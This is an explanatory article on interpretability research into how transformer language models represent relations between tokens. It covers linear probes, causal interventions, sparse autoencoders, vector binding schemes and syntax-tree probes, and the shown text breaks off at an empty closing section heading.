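# How transformers encode relations between tokens: evidence from linear methods and sparse autoencoders

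## What would it mean for a transformer to represent a relation between tokens?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer revises these vectors, and the model uses the final ones to compute a probability for every possible next token. Researchers therefore study the vectors to learn what a model extracts from a text. They have found a good deal of information there about single words and topics, such as whether a film review is favourable.

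But much of what a text conveys is how the things it mentions are related. For example, given only an unordered list of the words in "The ducks near the tower in Paris belong to Ann, and the geese belong to Ben," a reader could not tell who owns the geese. The question is whether a transformer's vectors represent these relations as well as the things they relate, and if so, in what form.

### How one position comes to hold facts about another

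*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual description of a transformer's internals. Each token position has a residual stream, a vector that starts as the token's embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token, whatever the context). Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers, which are small feed-forward networks that process each position separately. Only attention layers move information from one position to another.

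An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. At position i, a head does the following:

1. It computes a query from the vector xᵢ and a key from the vector xⱼ at each position up to i, and scores each pair by the inner product of query and key. A softmax turns the scores into weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one.
2. It forms the weighted sum rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ, where W_V is a learned matrix.
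3. It adds W_O rᵢ, with W_O another learned matrix, to the stream at position i.

The query and key matrices thus determine where the head copies from, while W_V and W_O determine what it copies. Suppose a model has to predict "belong" rather than "belongs" after "The ducks near the tower in Paris". The correct form depends on the grammatical number of "ducks", which is five tokens before "Paris", and two singular nouns come between "ducks" and the verb. A head at "Paris" that puts most of its attention weight on "ducks" can copy this information into the vector at "Paris", which then holds information about a different token. Elhage and colleagues often observed heads that copy some mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words.

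The attention head links the two positions through the weight Aᵢⱼ, but it adds only the copied content, W_O W_V xⱼ, scaled by that weight, to the residual stream. It does not record which position the content came from. The stream at "Paris" may therefore hold the information that the subject is plural, but nothing that identifies "ducks" as the subject. In that case, attention has computed the relation, but the activations do not store it. A search confined to the residual stream would miss the relation even though the model had relied on it.

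### A sum of directions has no order

Most work on the contents of these vectors starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each feature (each property that it keeps track of) as a direction in activation space. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write it as

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

where each vᵢ is a vector of length one that stands for a feature and aᵢ is the strength of that feature in x. There can be more features than dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. It works because only a few of the aᵢ differ from zero at any time and the directions are nearly perpendicular, so that the inner product of x with vᵢ gives back roughly aᵢ.

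The linear representation hypothesis has quickly become popular, but it is still imprecise. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The strong version, that models represent all features linearly, has counterexamples, such as models that represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that models represent some features linearly, is nearly unfalsifiable because finding a nonlinear feature doesn't rule out linear ones elsewhere. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that every claim should specify the model, the location in it, the feature and the dataset.

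A plain sum of feature vectors encodes a set of features, but not how they are related. Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate this with a duck on a capybara. If the scene is represented by adding vectors for "duck", "capybara" and "on", then a capybara on a duck has the same representation, because the order of addition doesn't change the sum.

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are intrinsically limited in expressing directed relations for this sort of reason. Many of the replies since then have proposed ways to bind items to their roles within vectors, such as separate directions for each role or shared identity tags.

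### Four kinds of relation

"Relation" covers several different things in this literature, and the sentence about the ducks contains four of them.

The first kind of relation is syntactic: "ducks" is the subject of "belong", and "near the tower" modifies "ducks". The second is binding stated in the text, which pairs the ducks with Ann and the geese with Ben. Swapping the two names changes the bindings but leaves the grammar the same. The third is factual, such as the relation between Paris and France. A model can supply this link only from facts learned in training, and the second term need not appear in the text, as France does not here. The fourth is inclusion between concepts, since ducks are birds and birds are animals.

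Syntax and bindings differ from one text to the next, so a model has to work them out each time, and attention is the natural place to look for how it does so. Facts and inclusions hold across texts, so the model's weights can store them, and a single token's vector might reflect them without information from surrounding tokens. A linear code for facts about capital cities would therefore be poor evidence of a linear code for bindings such as who owns which bird.

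### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a linear map that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. For a single feature, the probe computes the inner product of a vector b with the activation vector x and usually adds an offset. A probe for a relation needs two vectors as input. A common form is the bilinear probe, which scores token j as the partner of token i by hⱼᵀAhᵢ, where hᵢ and hⱼ are the tokens' vectors and A is a trained matrix. It then picks the token j with the highest score.

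A failed linear probe does not prove that a feature is missing or that the model represents it non-linearly. If x is the weighted sum above, the probe for feature i also picks up every other active feature j, in proportion to the inner product of bᵢ and vⱼ. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows how this interference increases the number of dimensions needed. Suppose at most k of m features are active at once. With unrestricted decoding, a number of dimensions that grows like k·log(m/k) is enough to recover them all. If the decoder has to be linear, the number must grow at least like (k²/log k)·log(m/k), which is nearly quadratic in k. A model could therefore represent its features as a linear sum without having enough dimensions for a linear decoder to recover them accurately.

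In a causal intervention, researchers change an activation during a run and check whether the output changes as predicted. They may delete a direction from the residual stream (ablation), block one attention weight (knockout), or copy in an activation from another run (patching). In the ducks example, they would run the model on "The duck near the tower in Paris" and "The ducks near the tower in Paris", then copy the vector at "Paris" from the singular run into the plural one. If the prediction switches from "belong" to "belongs", that vector carried the subject's number and the model used it.

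Probes and interventions both presuppose that somebody has thought of the property to look for. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to do without that. It is a small network that compresses nothing; it re-expresses an activation x as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. In the form that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used, an encoder computes

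z = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and a decoder computes the reconstruction x̂ = b_d + W_d z. Each entry of z, together with its column of W_d, is a latent: the entry shows how active the latent is, and the column gives its direction. Training minimises the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

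A made-up example in two dimensions shows the penalty's effect. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) for "duck", (0, 1) for "on top" and (0.6, 0.8) for "duck on top", the offsets are zero, and the activation is (1.8, 2.4). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly from either the first two latents, with strengths 1.8 and 2.4, or the third alone, with strength 3. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the strengths, which is 4.2 for the pair and 3 for the single latent, so training favours the single latent. A reader of the SAE can then see that the duck is the thing on top, whereas without that latent the activation would be split into "duck" and "on top", which is again a set that doesn't show what is on top.

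### When the probe learns the relation itself

Suppose a probe finds the grammatical parent of each word with 90% accuracy. The vectors may encode the parse, or the probe may have learned the grammar from its own training data. The vectors certainly encode which word is at each position, and from that alone a flexible probe with enough labelled sentences can learn that "the" attaches to a noun shortly after it.

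Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking probes with a control task, in which each word type follows a random rule that no language model could have learned. In the version for grammatical links, the experimenter randomly assigns each word type to always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe can master this task only by memorising the rule for each word type. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

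On ELMo, a recurrent network from before transformers became dominant, the bilinear probe found the right parent for 89.0% of words and scored 82.4% on the control task, which uses random rules. Its selectivity was therefore 6.6 points. A probe with one hidden layer found the right parent for 92.3% of words but scored 93.0% on the control task, so its extra accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity is also sensitive to how the probe is trained. With dropout, a standard regularisation method, the bilinear probe's selectivity rose from 6.6 to 16.7 points while its accuracy barely changed.

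*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are rather trivial and unlike language, because they can be solved ideally by pure memorisation. A control task gives "love" the same label every time, even though the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The objection seems right, and it means that a control task rules out only the shortcut it imitates, so other shortcuts need their own controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict whether patching in a given hidden state will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could exploit position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes still beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in LLaMA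 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

### Decodable, used, shown as a latent

Evidence that a transformer represents a relation can meet three standards: the relation can be decoded from the activations, the model uses it, and an SAE has a latent for it. Even a selective probe establishes only the first, and establishing the second requires an intervention. Meeting one standard doesn't guarantee meeting the next.

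Toy tasks show most clearly that a transformer may not use the information a probe can decode from it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer, one-head transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could read the nesting depth from the residual stream (on the harder variants, the correlation with the true depth was 0.67), but deleting the depth directions did not reduce the model's accuracy. Masking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for a random link. When the same architecture was trained on subject–verb agreement, masking the link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs.

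Attention computes this relation in passing, much as in the duck example. However, further interventions on queries and keys showed that the decoded directions do help steer attention. Such a clean split may also be more likely in models this small, on tasks that depend on finding one token.

Meeting the second standard also doesn't guarantee meeting the first. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from those tokens. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the object tokens, but patching them had little effect on the prediction.

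Interventions can also mislead, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes both false positives and false negatives. A patch can change the answer by activating a normally dormant pathway, even though the model never computed the answer that way. If two pathways carry the same relation, deleting one may change nothing, so the relation looks unnecessary even though the model uses it.

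SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations sparsely, and this objective includes neither the model's output nor any relation. A latent can therefore represent something that the model hardly uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B into SAE latents. Deleting 16 latents that affected both the probe and the model's output flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 latents that mainly affected the probe and 1% for 16 random latents. This is a preprint on one model and one task, which concerns truth rather than relations. On held-out data, with somewhat larger sets of latents, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%.

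The reverse failure, where the model uses a relation but no latent shows it, is more worrying for relations. The SAE in that experiment left a normalised squared error of 0.21, so its latents missed a fair part of the activation. A latent for a special case can also fire in place of the general one (feature absorption), so information may be present even when the latent for it does not fire. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that when a search for a grammatical latent finds nothing, the cause may be the choice of activations, the constraints on the dictionary, its training data or the encoder.

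## In what forms could vectors carry a relation?

Whether a probe or an SAE finds a relation depends on how the model encodes it, and a model could encode which of two animals is on top in several ways. Wattenberg and Viégas surveyed the codes that researchers have proposed over several decades and worked out what an SAE would find under many of them. To compare the codes, let (1, 0) stand for a duck and (0, 1) for a capybara, where the animal on top comes first in each pair. Adding the two vectors gives (1, 1) whichever animal is on top.

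### Separate directions for each role

The simplest way to keep the order is to encode the second item in two more coordinates. A duck on a capybara becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), and a capybara on a duck becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). The first two coordinates show what is on top and the last two show what is underneath.

This doubles the length of the vector, whereas a transformer's residual stream has a fixed width n. Additive matrix binding gets the same effect within n dimensions. It represents the ordered pair (x, y) as

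r = Ax + By

where A and B are two fixed n × n matrices. Suppose they are random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. They turn each feature direction vᵢ into two new directions, Avᵢ and Bvᵢ. When n is large, all of these are probably close to perpendicular. There is plenty of room for them, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, as Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*. A reader (a later layer, say, or a researcher with a probe) can test for a duck on top by taking the inner product of r with A·duck, and for a duck underneath by using B·duck instead. The result is close to 1 if the duck is there and close to 0 if it isn't.

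*Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (Gallant and Okaywe, 2013) uses this method to encode sentences. For "The smart girl saw the gray elephant", it multiplies the sum for "the smart girl" by an actor matrix, the vector for "saw" by a verb matrix and the sum for "the gray elephant" by an object matrix, and adds the results. This groups "smart" with "girl" because the same matrix transforms both.

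Summed vectors interfere with one another, and the more of them there are, the more dimensions are needed to keep the interference low. Gallant and Okaywe estimated how many dimensions are needed to distinguish all the summed vectors from all the others at least 98% of the time, assuming random vectors with entries of +1 and −1. For 20 summed vectors and 1,000 others, 899 dimensions are enough, while 100 summed vectors and 100,000 others require about 6,900. The required dimension grows linearly with the number of vectors in the sum but only logarithmically with the number of alternatives. By this estimate, a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions could hold a few dozen items. A trained network might do better or worse, since it need not use random vectors.

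The matrices also have to be similar in scale. *Orthogonal Matrices for MBAT Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2022) points out that if the entries of the actor matrix are much larger than those of the object matrix, the actor's contribution overwhelms the object's. Nesting makes this worse because each level multiplies by another matrix. Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they preserve the length of the vectors they multiply.

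Representing a tree requires an encoding that can be nested. If a parent node has left child c₁ and right child c₂, its vector can be M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, where M₁ and M₂ are matrices for the two positions, and the same formula applies again one level up. The left child of a right child is then multiplied by M₂M₁, and the right child of a left child by M₁M₂. These products generally differ, so each position in the tree has its own transformation.

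Additive matrix binding is the natural first guess for transformers because an attention head adds terms of a very similar form, W_O W_V xⱼ, to the stream, so each head could write to its own slot. Wattenberg and Viégas call the analogy suggestive but not exact. A single head's matrix has low rank, so it discards most directions. The matrices of different heads may not send features to nearly perpendicular directions, and a head's matrix may be close to the identity, which would make the copied feature nearly coincide with the original. Even if the slots exist, they may overlap in superposition rather than each having a separate subspace.

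### Products of vectors

Additive binding ties each item to a role, but it doesn't tie the items to each other. This makes some sets of pairs indistinguishable when one vector has to describe them all. For example, let the four coordinates of a vector stand for duck on top, capybara on top, duck below and capybara below. A duck on a capybara plus a capybara on a duck gives (1, 0, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1, 1). A duck on a duck plus a capybara on a capybara gives the same vector, (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1). Kleyko and colleagues describe this kind of ambiguity in plain sums as the "superposition catastrophe", and here it recurs in sums of pairs whose items are already bound to roles.

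The outer product avoids it. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed building representations of structures from products of this kind, and for two items x and y the formula is

r = xyᵀ

This is an n × n table whose entry in row i and column j is xᵢyⱼ. For a duck on a capybara, the table has a single 1 in row 1, column 2, so written out row by row it is (0, 1, 0, 0). The reverse order gives (0, 0, 1, 0). Each entry stands for a pair of items, so the two scenes that additive binding confuses become (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying the table by one item's vector recovers the other's up to a scale factor, since ry = x(yᵀy) = ‖y‖²x.

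But the table has n² entries, or 16 million for a stream 4,000 numbers wide. Much of the work on vector symbolic architectures, which encode symbolic structures in long vectors, aims to compress the product back into n dimensions. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) compares eleven of these architectures.

The best known is circular convolution, which adds up all table entries whose row and column numbers have the same sum, with sums wrapping around at the vector's length. Convolving x with y gives the same result as convolving y with x, which is (0, 1) in the example. Its users therefore bind each item to a vector for its role and add the results, so that "Mary loves pizza" becomes (actor ∗ Mary) + (verb ∗ loves) + (object ∗ pizza), where ∗ is the convolution. To find the actor, a reader convolves the total with the inverse of the actor vector.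 This gives Mary plus noise from the other two terms, and a clean-up step then picks the closest vector from a list of known items.

Another method, for vectors of zeros and ones, combines x with a shuffled copy of y as r = x ⊕ P(y), where P rearranges the entries and ⊕ gives 1 wherever exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Anyone who knows y can recover x exactly by computing r ⊕ P(y). The method needs very long vectors. In the duck example, the vectors have only two entries, so the only possible shuffle swaps them, and both orders of x and y give (0, 0).

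Smolensky's tensor product representation also binds items to roles. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) write it as Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ, where fᵢ is the vector for an item, called a filler, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and ⊗ is the outer product. For the sequence 5, 2, 4, the filler 5 goes with the role "first element", 2 with "second element", and 4 with "third element". The sum is a matrix, which they flatten into one vector and compress with a linear map.

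If the role vectors are fixed, this is equivalent to additive matrix binding. For a given role, taking the product, writing it out and compressing it are all linear in the filler, so together they amount to one matrix for that role. With (1, 0) for "on top" and (0, 1) for "underneath", the two scenes are again (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The outer product differs from additive matrix binding only when both of the items it multiplies can vary.

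It is doubtful that transformers use tensor codes. Wattenberg and Viégas note that these codes don't obviously map onto deep learning architectures, and that a study of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, found little sign of them. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets attention as a form of binding and unbinding, but it argues from the architecture and doesn't show that a trained model uses such a code.

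### Order by magnitude

A code can also keep the order without any new directions, by giving the first item more weight:

r = 2x + y

A duck on a capybara is then (2, 1) and a capybara on a duck is (1, 2), so the larger entry marks the top animal. Formally, this is additive matrix binding with A = 2I and B = I, where I is the identity matrix. Strength then can't also encode anything else, such as confidence. If the model's confidence that the top animal is a duck drops to half, the duck's weight falls from 2 to 1, which is also the weight of a duck that is certainly underneath.

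The survey doesn't cover this code, but there is good evidence that small recurrent networks learn a version of it. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024) trained gated recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. These networks read one token at a time and must store the whole sequence in a single vector before repeating it. The largest networks, with vectors of 512 or 1,024 numbers, gave each position its own subspace. Swapping the contents of those subspaces between two runs changed the output as predicted in 91% and 100% of cases, respectively.

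In networks with 64 numbers, the same swap never worked. These networks gave a token the same direction at every position and marked the position by scale, with later tokens smaller. Replacing a token by adding the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, scaled for the position, changed the output as predicted 87% of the time. With 30 possible tokens, the network needs 30 directions, instead of nearly 300 if every token has a separate direction for each position.

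The drawback is that only the largest item can be read directly. The network outputs that token, receives it as its next input and removes it from the vector, which exposes the next one. Neither a linear probe nor a small neural network that tried to decode all the positions at once could recover the sequence. Numerical precision also limits how many items fit in the vector. Csordás and colleagues expect that transformers could learn such codes too, but they didn't test any transformers. *Order by Scale* has since reported a code based on relative magnitude in a toy transformer.

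### Relations between two token vectors

In all the codes so far, one vector holds both items. But a transformer has a vector at every token, so the relation can also be encoded in how two of these vectors compare.

The difference between them is one possibility. If the vectors hold only "duck" and "capybara", the difference is (1, −1) whether or not the animals are touching, so the context has to have changed them. Suppose earlier layers have added a third coordinate for height. The duck is now (1, 0, 1) and the capybara (0, 1, 0), and the third coordinate of their difference is 1 if the duck is on top and −1 if it is underneath. Linear relational embedding, which Paccanaro and Hinton proposed in 2001, is more general. Tokens i and j stand in a relation if

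tᵢ ≈ Atⱼ + b

where the matrix A and the offset b depend only on the relation. A reader who has one vector can compute roughly where the other should be. But the formula gives a single answer for each tⱼ, which is fine for the capital of a country and awkward for the children of a parent. A reader also has to know which pair of tokens to compare.

A pointer stores an address. Transformers have vectors p₁, p₂, … that mark positions in the text, and a head could write one of them into another token's stream:

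tᵢ + Aᵣpⱼ

with a matrix Aᵣ for the relation r. In "duck on capybara", the capybara is the third word, so the duck's vector would gain the term A_on·p₃. A reader tests the vector against A_on·p₁, A_on·p₂ and so on, finds the match at 3, and then has to visit position 3 to learn what is there. A probe for "capybara" at the duck's position would find nothing, although the model has stored the relation.

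The last code is a shared identifier, much like a key that links two tables in a database. Some matrix A_id extracts a tag from each token's vector, and two tokens belong together if their tags nearly match:

A_id tᵢ ≈ A_id tⱼ

Shared tags can represent that the ducks belong to Ann and the geese belong to Ben. The ducks and Ann might both carry the tag (0.6, 0.8), and the geese and Ben (−0.8, 0.6). But sharing a tag is symmetric. If the duck and the capybara shared one, it would show that they form a pair but not which one is on top, so a directed relation between two things of the same kind also needs a role marker. Wattenberg and Viégas took the idea of shared tags from experiments by Feng and Steinhardt on how language models link entities to their attributes.

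### What a sparse autoencoder would find

In 2024, Wattenberg and Viégas offered their predictions about SAEs as conjectures. They reasoned from idealised cases, ran no experiments and said that settling the questions would take much work.

Wattenberg and Viégas calculated that under additive binding, an SAE would probably learn two latents for each concept. Suppose there are m random feature directions, v₁, …, vₘ, each active in x with probability 1/m, independently of the others, and y follows the same distribution. The model stores z = x + Ay, where A is random. Then z is a sparse sum of 2m nearly perpendicular directions, v₁, …, vₘ and Av₁, …, Avₘ, and an SAE trained on many such vectors will probably find all 2m. It would have one latent for a duck on top and another for a duck underneath, and nothing would show that both are about ducks. They call these duplicates echo features. Lists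 of three would produce three copies of each concept, and trees could produce more.

Echo features would clutter a dictionary, but they would also reveal the relation, because each latent would represent both an item and its role. If a single matrix mapped many latents onto their supposed echoes, that would be strong evidence for additive binding, and researchers could then use the matrix to sort the dictionary.

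The derivation depends on its assumptions. If A is close to the identity, a feature and its echo have nearly the same direction and may share a latent. If ducks are always on top in the training data, there is no second duck direction to find. Even when a code is known to be additive, SAEs may not separate it into clean latents, as *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports for a toy model with a nearly additive code.

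For outer products the number of directions is much larger. If x = Σ aᵢvᵢ and y = Σ bⱼvⱼ, and π is the linear map that compresses the table to n dimensions, then

π(xyᵀ) = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ π(vᵢvⱼᵀ)

so there is a potential feature for every ordered pair, m² in all. With 10,000 features that makes 100 million. Most of them would hardly ever occur. If two features are each active on one token in 10,000, independently of each other, they coincide on one token in 100 million. An SAE might have latents for "inspiring" and for "architecture" but none for "inspiring architecture", simply because its training data contained too few examples. Wattenberg and Viégas call information of this sort, which a model represents but these methods don't reveal, dark matter.

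They see a possible sign of such products in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained. It has separate latents for prepositions in scientific or statistical contexts and prepositions in discussions of poetry, rather than a single latent for English prepositions. This is weak evidence that the model multiplies anything, because the sparsity penalty can favour a single latent for a frequent combination even when the model stores a plain sum, as it did with "duck on top" in the two-dimensional example of the previous section.

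Identifiers could be dark matter that is even harder for an SAE to learn. An SAE learns a direction because it recurs across many texts. The tags only have to match within a text and differ from the other tags there, so Ann's tag could be (0.6, 0.8) in one text and something unrelated in the next. If the tags are effectively random, they form no clusters, and more data wouldn't help an SAE learn them. A linear probe for a fixed concept would fail too, since no concept corresponds to a given tag. A method that compares two tokens could still find matching tags.

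The same limitation applies to differences, because a standard SAE receives one token's vector at a time. In the height example, it could find latents for "duck" and "high up", but none for "on". Wattenberg and Viégas therefore suggest training dictionaries on differences between tokens. An SAE should find pointers more easily, because positions recur from text to text, but the latents for pointers would look like position markers and be hard to recognise as relations.

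A magnitude code would keep the number of latents at m and encode the order in their activation values. Many SAE analyses record only whether a latent is on or off, so they would reduce both (2, 1) and (1, 2) to "duck and capybara". *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* reports toy-model latents whose values vary with the order.

### Why the best probe may be a poor way to steer

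Echo features could also explain why the best vector for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best vector for steering it. Researchers often try to steer a behaviour by pushing activations along a direction that predicts it. Wattenberg and Viégas cite four papers in which a different vector worked better, and they call this a predict/control discrepancy.

Their hypothetical example is a layer that adds information about the previous token to each token's vector:

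tᵢ′ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁

If v is the direction for toxic content before this layer, then after it v represents a toxic current token and Av represents a toxic previous one. Suppose someone trains a probe on the last token of each prompt, and this token is always a harmless function word. The component along v is then always zero, so the probe learns Av and may predict toxic output very well.

The probe's direction may not be the best one for steering, because the model may give v and Av different weights. In an invented example, the toxicity of the next word equals three times the component along v plus the component along Av. Moving the activation one unit against the probe's direction, Av, lowers the toxicity by 1. Moving it one unit against v lowers the toxicity by 3, and moving it one unit against the best direction, a mixture of three parts v to one part Av, lowers it by about 3.2. The probe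 found a feature that the model uses, but most of the control over toxicity comes from v, which never varied in the probe's training data. Even with a dictionary that contained both latents, somebody would still have to find the right mixture by experiment.

The discrepancy alone is poor evidence for echo features. Steering can also fail for the simpler reason that the probe decodes a property the model doesn't use. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to find the supposed echo and show that steering along it changes the output.

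## Can a sentence's syntax tree be read from the distances between its token vectors?

One of the codes in the previous section stores a relation in the difference between two tokens' vectors. Grammar is a good place to look for such a code, because linguists have annotated the relations between words in many thousands of sentences. The usual annotation is a dependency tree, in which every word except the root (usually the main verb) depends on another word, called its head. Each link has a label that gives its type, such as subject or determiner.

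In "The ducks near the tower in Paris belong to Ann", the Universal Dependencies scheme makes "belong" the root. "Ducks" depends on "belong" as its subject, while "tower" depends on "ducks" and "Paris" on "tower", both as modifiers. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. "Ducks" is six words from "belong" in the text but only one link away in the tree, while "Paris", right next to "belong" in the text, is three links away. A model that had these distances could choose the plural verb by matching it to the preceding noun closest to it in the tree. The distances also determine the tree, apart from the types and directions of its links, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1.

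### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a linear map that turns distances between vectors into distances in the tree. Their structural probe consists of a single matrix B. If words i and j have the vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, the predicted tree distance is

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B on annotated sentences to minimise

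Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

where d(i, j) is the true number of links between the two words and |s| is the number of words in sentence s. Dividing by |s|² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating. The same B has to work for every sentence.

To score the probe, Hewitt and Manning predicted the distance between every pair of words in a test sentence and built the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest possible total distance. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of true links that this tree contains. They also computed the rank correlation between true and predicted distances across all pairs of words. One of the models they tested was BERT, an early transformer that learned to fill in masked words and, unlike most current language models, reads a sentence in both directions. The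 results on newspaper sentences were as follows.

| Source of the distances | UUAS | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| The same vectors after a recurrent layer with random weights | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

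BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, but increasing B's output beyond 64 or 128 dimensions didn't improve accuracy. A separate probe used the squared length ‖Bhᵢ‖² to predict each word's depth, which is its number of links from the root. In BERT-large, it identified the root of 90.1% of sentences. Depth also gives the direction of a link, because the deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

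### Why squared distances fit a tree

Squared distances worked better than ordinary ones. Hewitt and Manning did not establish why, but suggested that it might have to do with the gradients during training. There is also a geometric reason why squared distances are suitable.

A chain of three words, a–b–c, can be represented by placing a at 0, b at e₁ and c at e₁ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. The squared distance between two words then equals the number of links between them, which is 1 for a and b, 1 for b and c, and 2 for a and c. The ordinary distance from a to c, however, is √2.

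The same method works for any tree. The root is at 0, each link has its own unit direction perpendicular to all the others, and each word's vector is the sum of the directions on its path from the root. Subtracting one word's vector from another's cancels the links their paths share and leaves one unit vector, with a plus or minus sign, for each link between the two words. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the difference is the number of those links. The squared length of a word's own vector is its depth, which the second probe is meant to measure.

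Ordinary Euclidean distances between token vectors can't match the path lengths in every syntax tree. Suppose a verb has three dependents, each at distance 1 from the verb and 2 from the other dependents. The verb would have to lie halfway between every pair of dependents. This is impossible, because the second and third dependents would both have to be directly opposite the first, which would put them at the same point. Squared distances can match this tree, with the verb at the origin and the dependents at the orthogonal unit vectors e₁, e₂ and e₃.

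An exact fit to the tree takes one dimension per link, so 64 dimensions are enough for a 65-word sentence. This may partly explain why small matrices worked so well, although a model would have to reuse the same directions across sentences.

### Adding the type and direction of a link

"The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have trees of the same shape, so distances don't show who is chasing whom. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that the direction of the difference vector carries this information. Their polar probe is again a single matrix B, trained on the structural probe's objective plus a second one. For two links with difference vectors s and s′, the second objective penalises

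(cos(Bs, Bs′) − 1)² if the links have the same type, and cos(Bs, Bs′)² if they don't.

This pushes links of the same type to be parallel and links of different types to be perpendicular. To classify a new link, the researchers averaged the transformed difference vectors of each type and chose the type whose average had the largest absolute cosine with the new link. The sign of the cosine showed which word was the head.

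The polar probe was tested on English web text, using layer 16 of BERT-large and of two 7-billion-parameter language models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The angle between two links predicted whether they had the same type with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for the structural probe. On a model with random weights, the polar probe scored 0.50, which is chance level. The labelled attachment score counts a link only if its words, direction and type are all correct. On this measure, the polar probe scored around 90% higher than the structural probe across the layers of Llama-2-7B. At layer 16 it reached 62.9% in Llama-2-7B, 60.6% in Mistral-7B and 70.2% in BERT-large. The UUAS was about the same for both probes, so the gain is entirely in types and directions.

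The comparison favors the polar probe because the structural probe was trained without labels. The raw activations are a better baseline, and they scored 0.80 without any probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues think this score is high because words of the same class cluster together. The difference between a determiner and a noun then points in roughly the same direction whether or not the model represents the two as related. Subjects and objects are harder to tell apart because both link a noun to a verb, but the polar probe gave them different directions too. Word order could account for part of this result, since English subjects usually come before the verb and objects after it.

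The two objectives also conflict. In the duck sentence, the link from "ducks" to "tower" has the same type as the link from "tower" to "Paris". If the matrix maps both links to the same unit vector e, then "ducks" and "Paris" differ by 2e, and their squared distance is 4 instead of 2. Two adjectives that modify the same noun would have the same vector, so their squared distance would be 0 instead of 2. No matrix can therefore satisfy both objectives exactly on ordinary text, so a polar code for syntax can only be approximate.

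### Nearby words and intervening nouns

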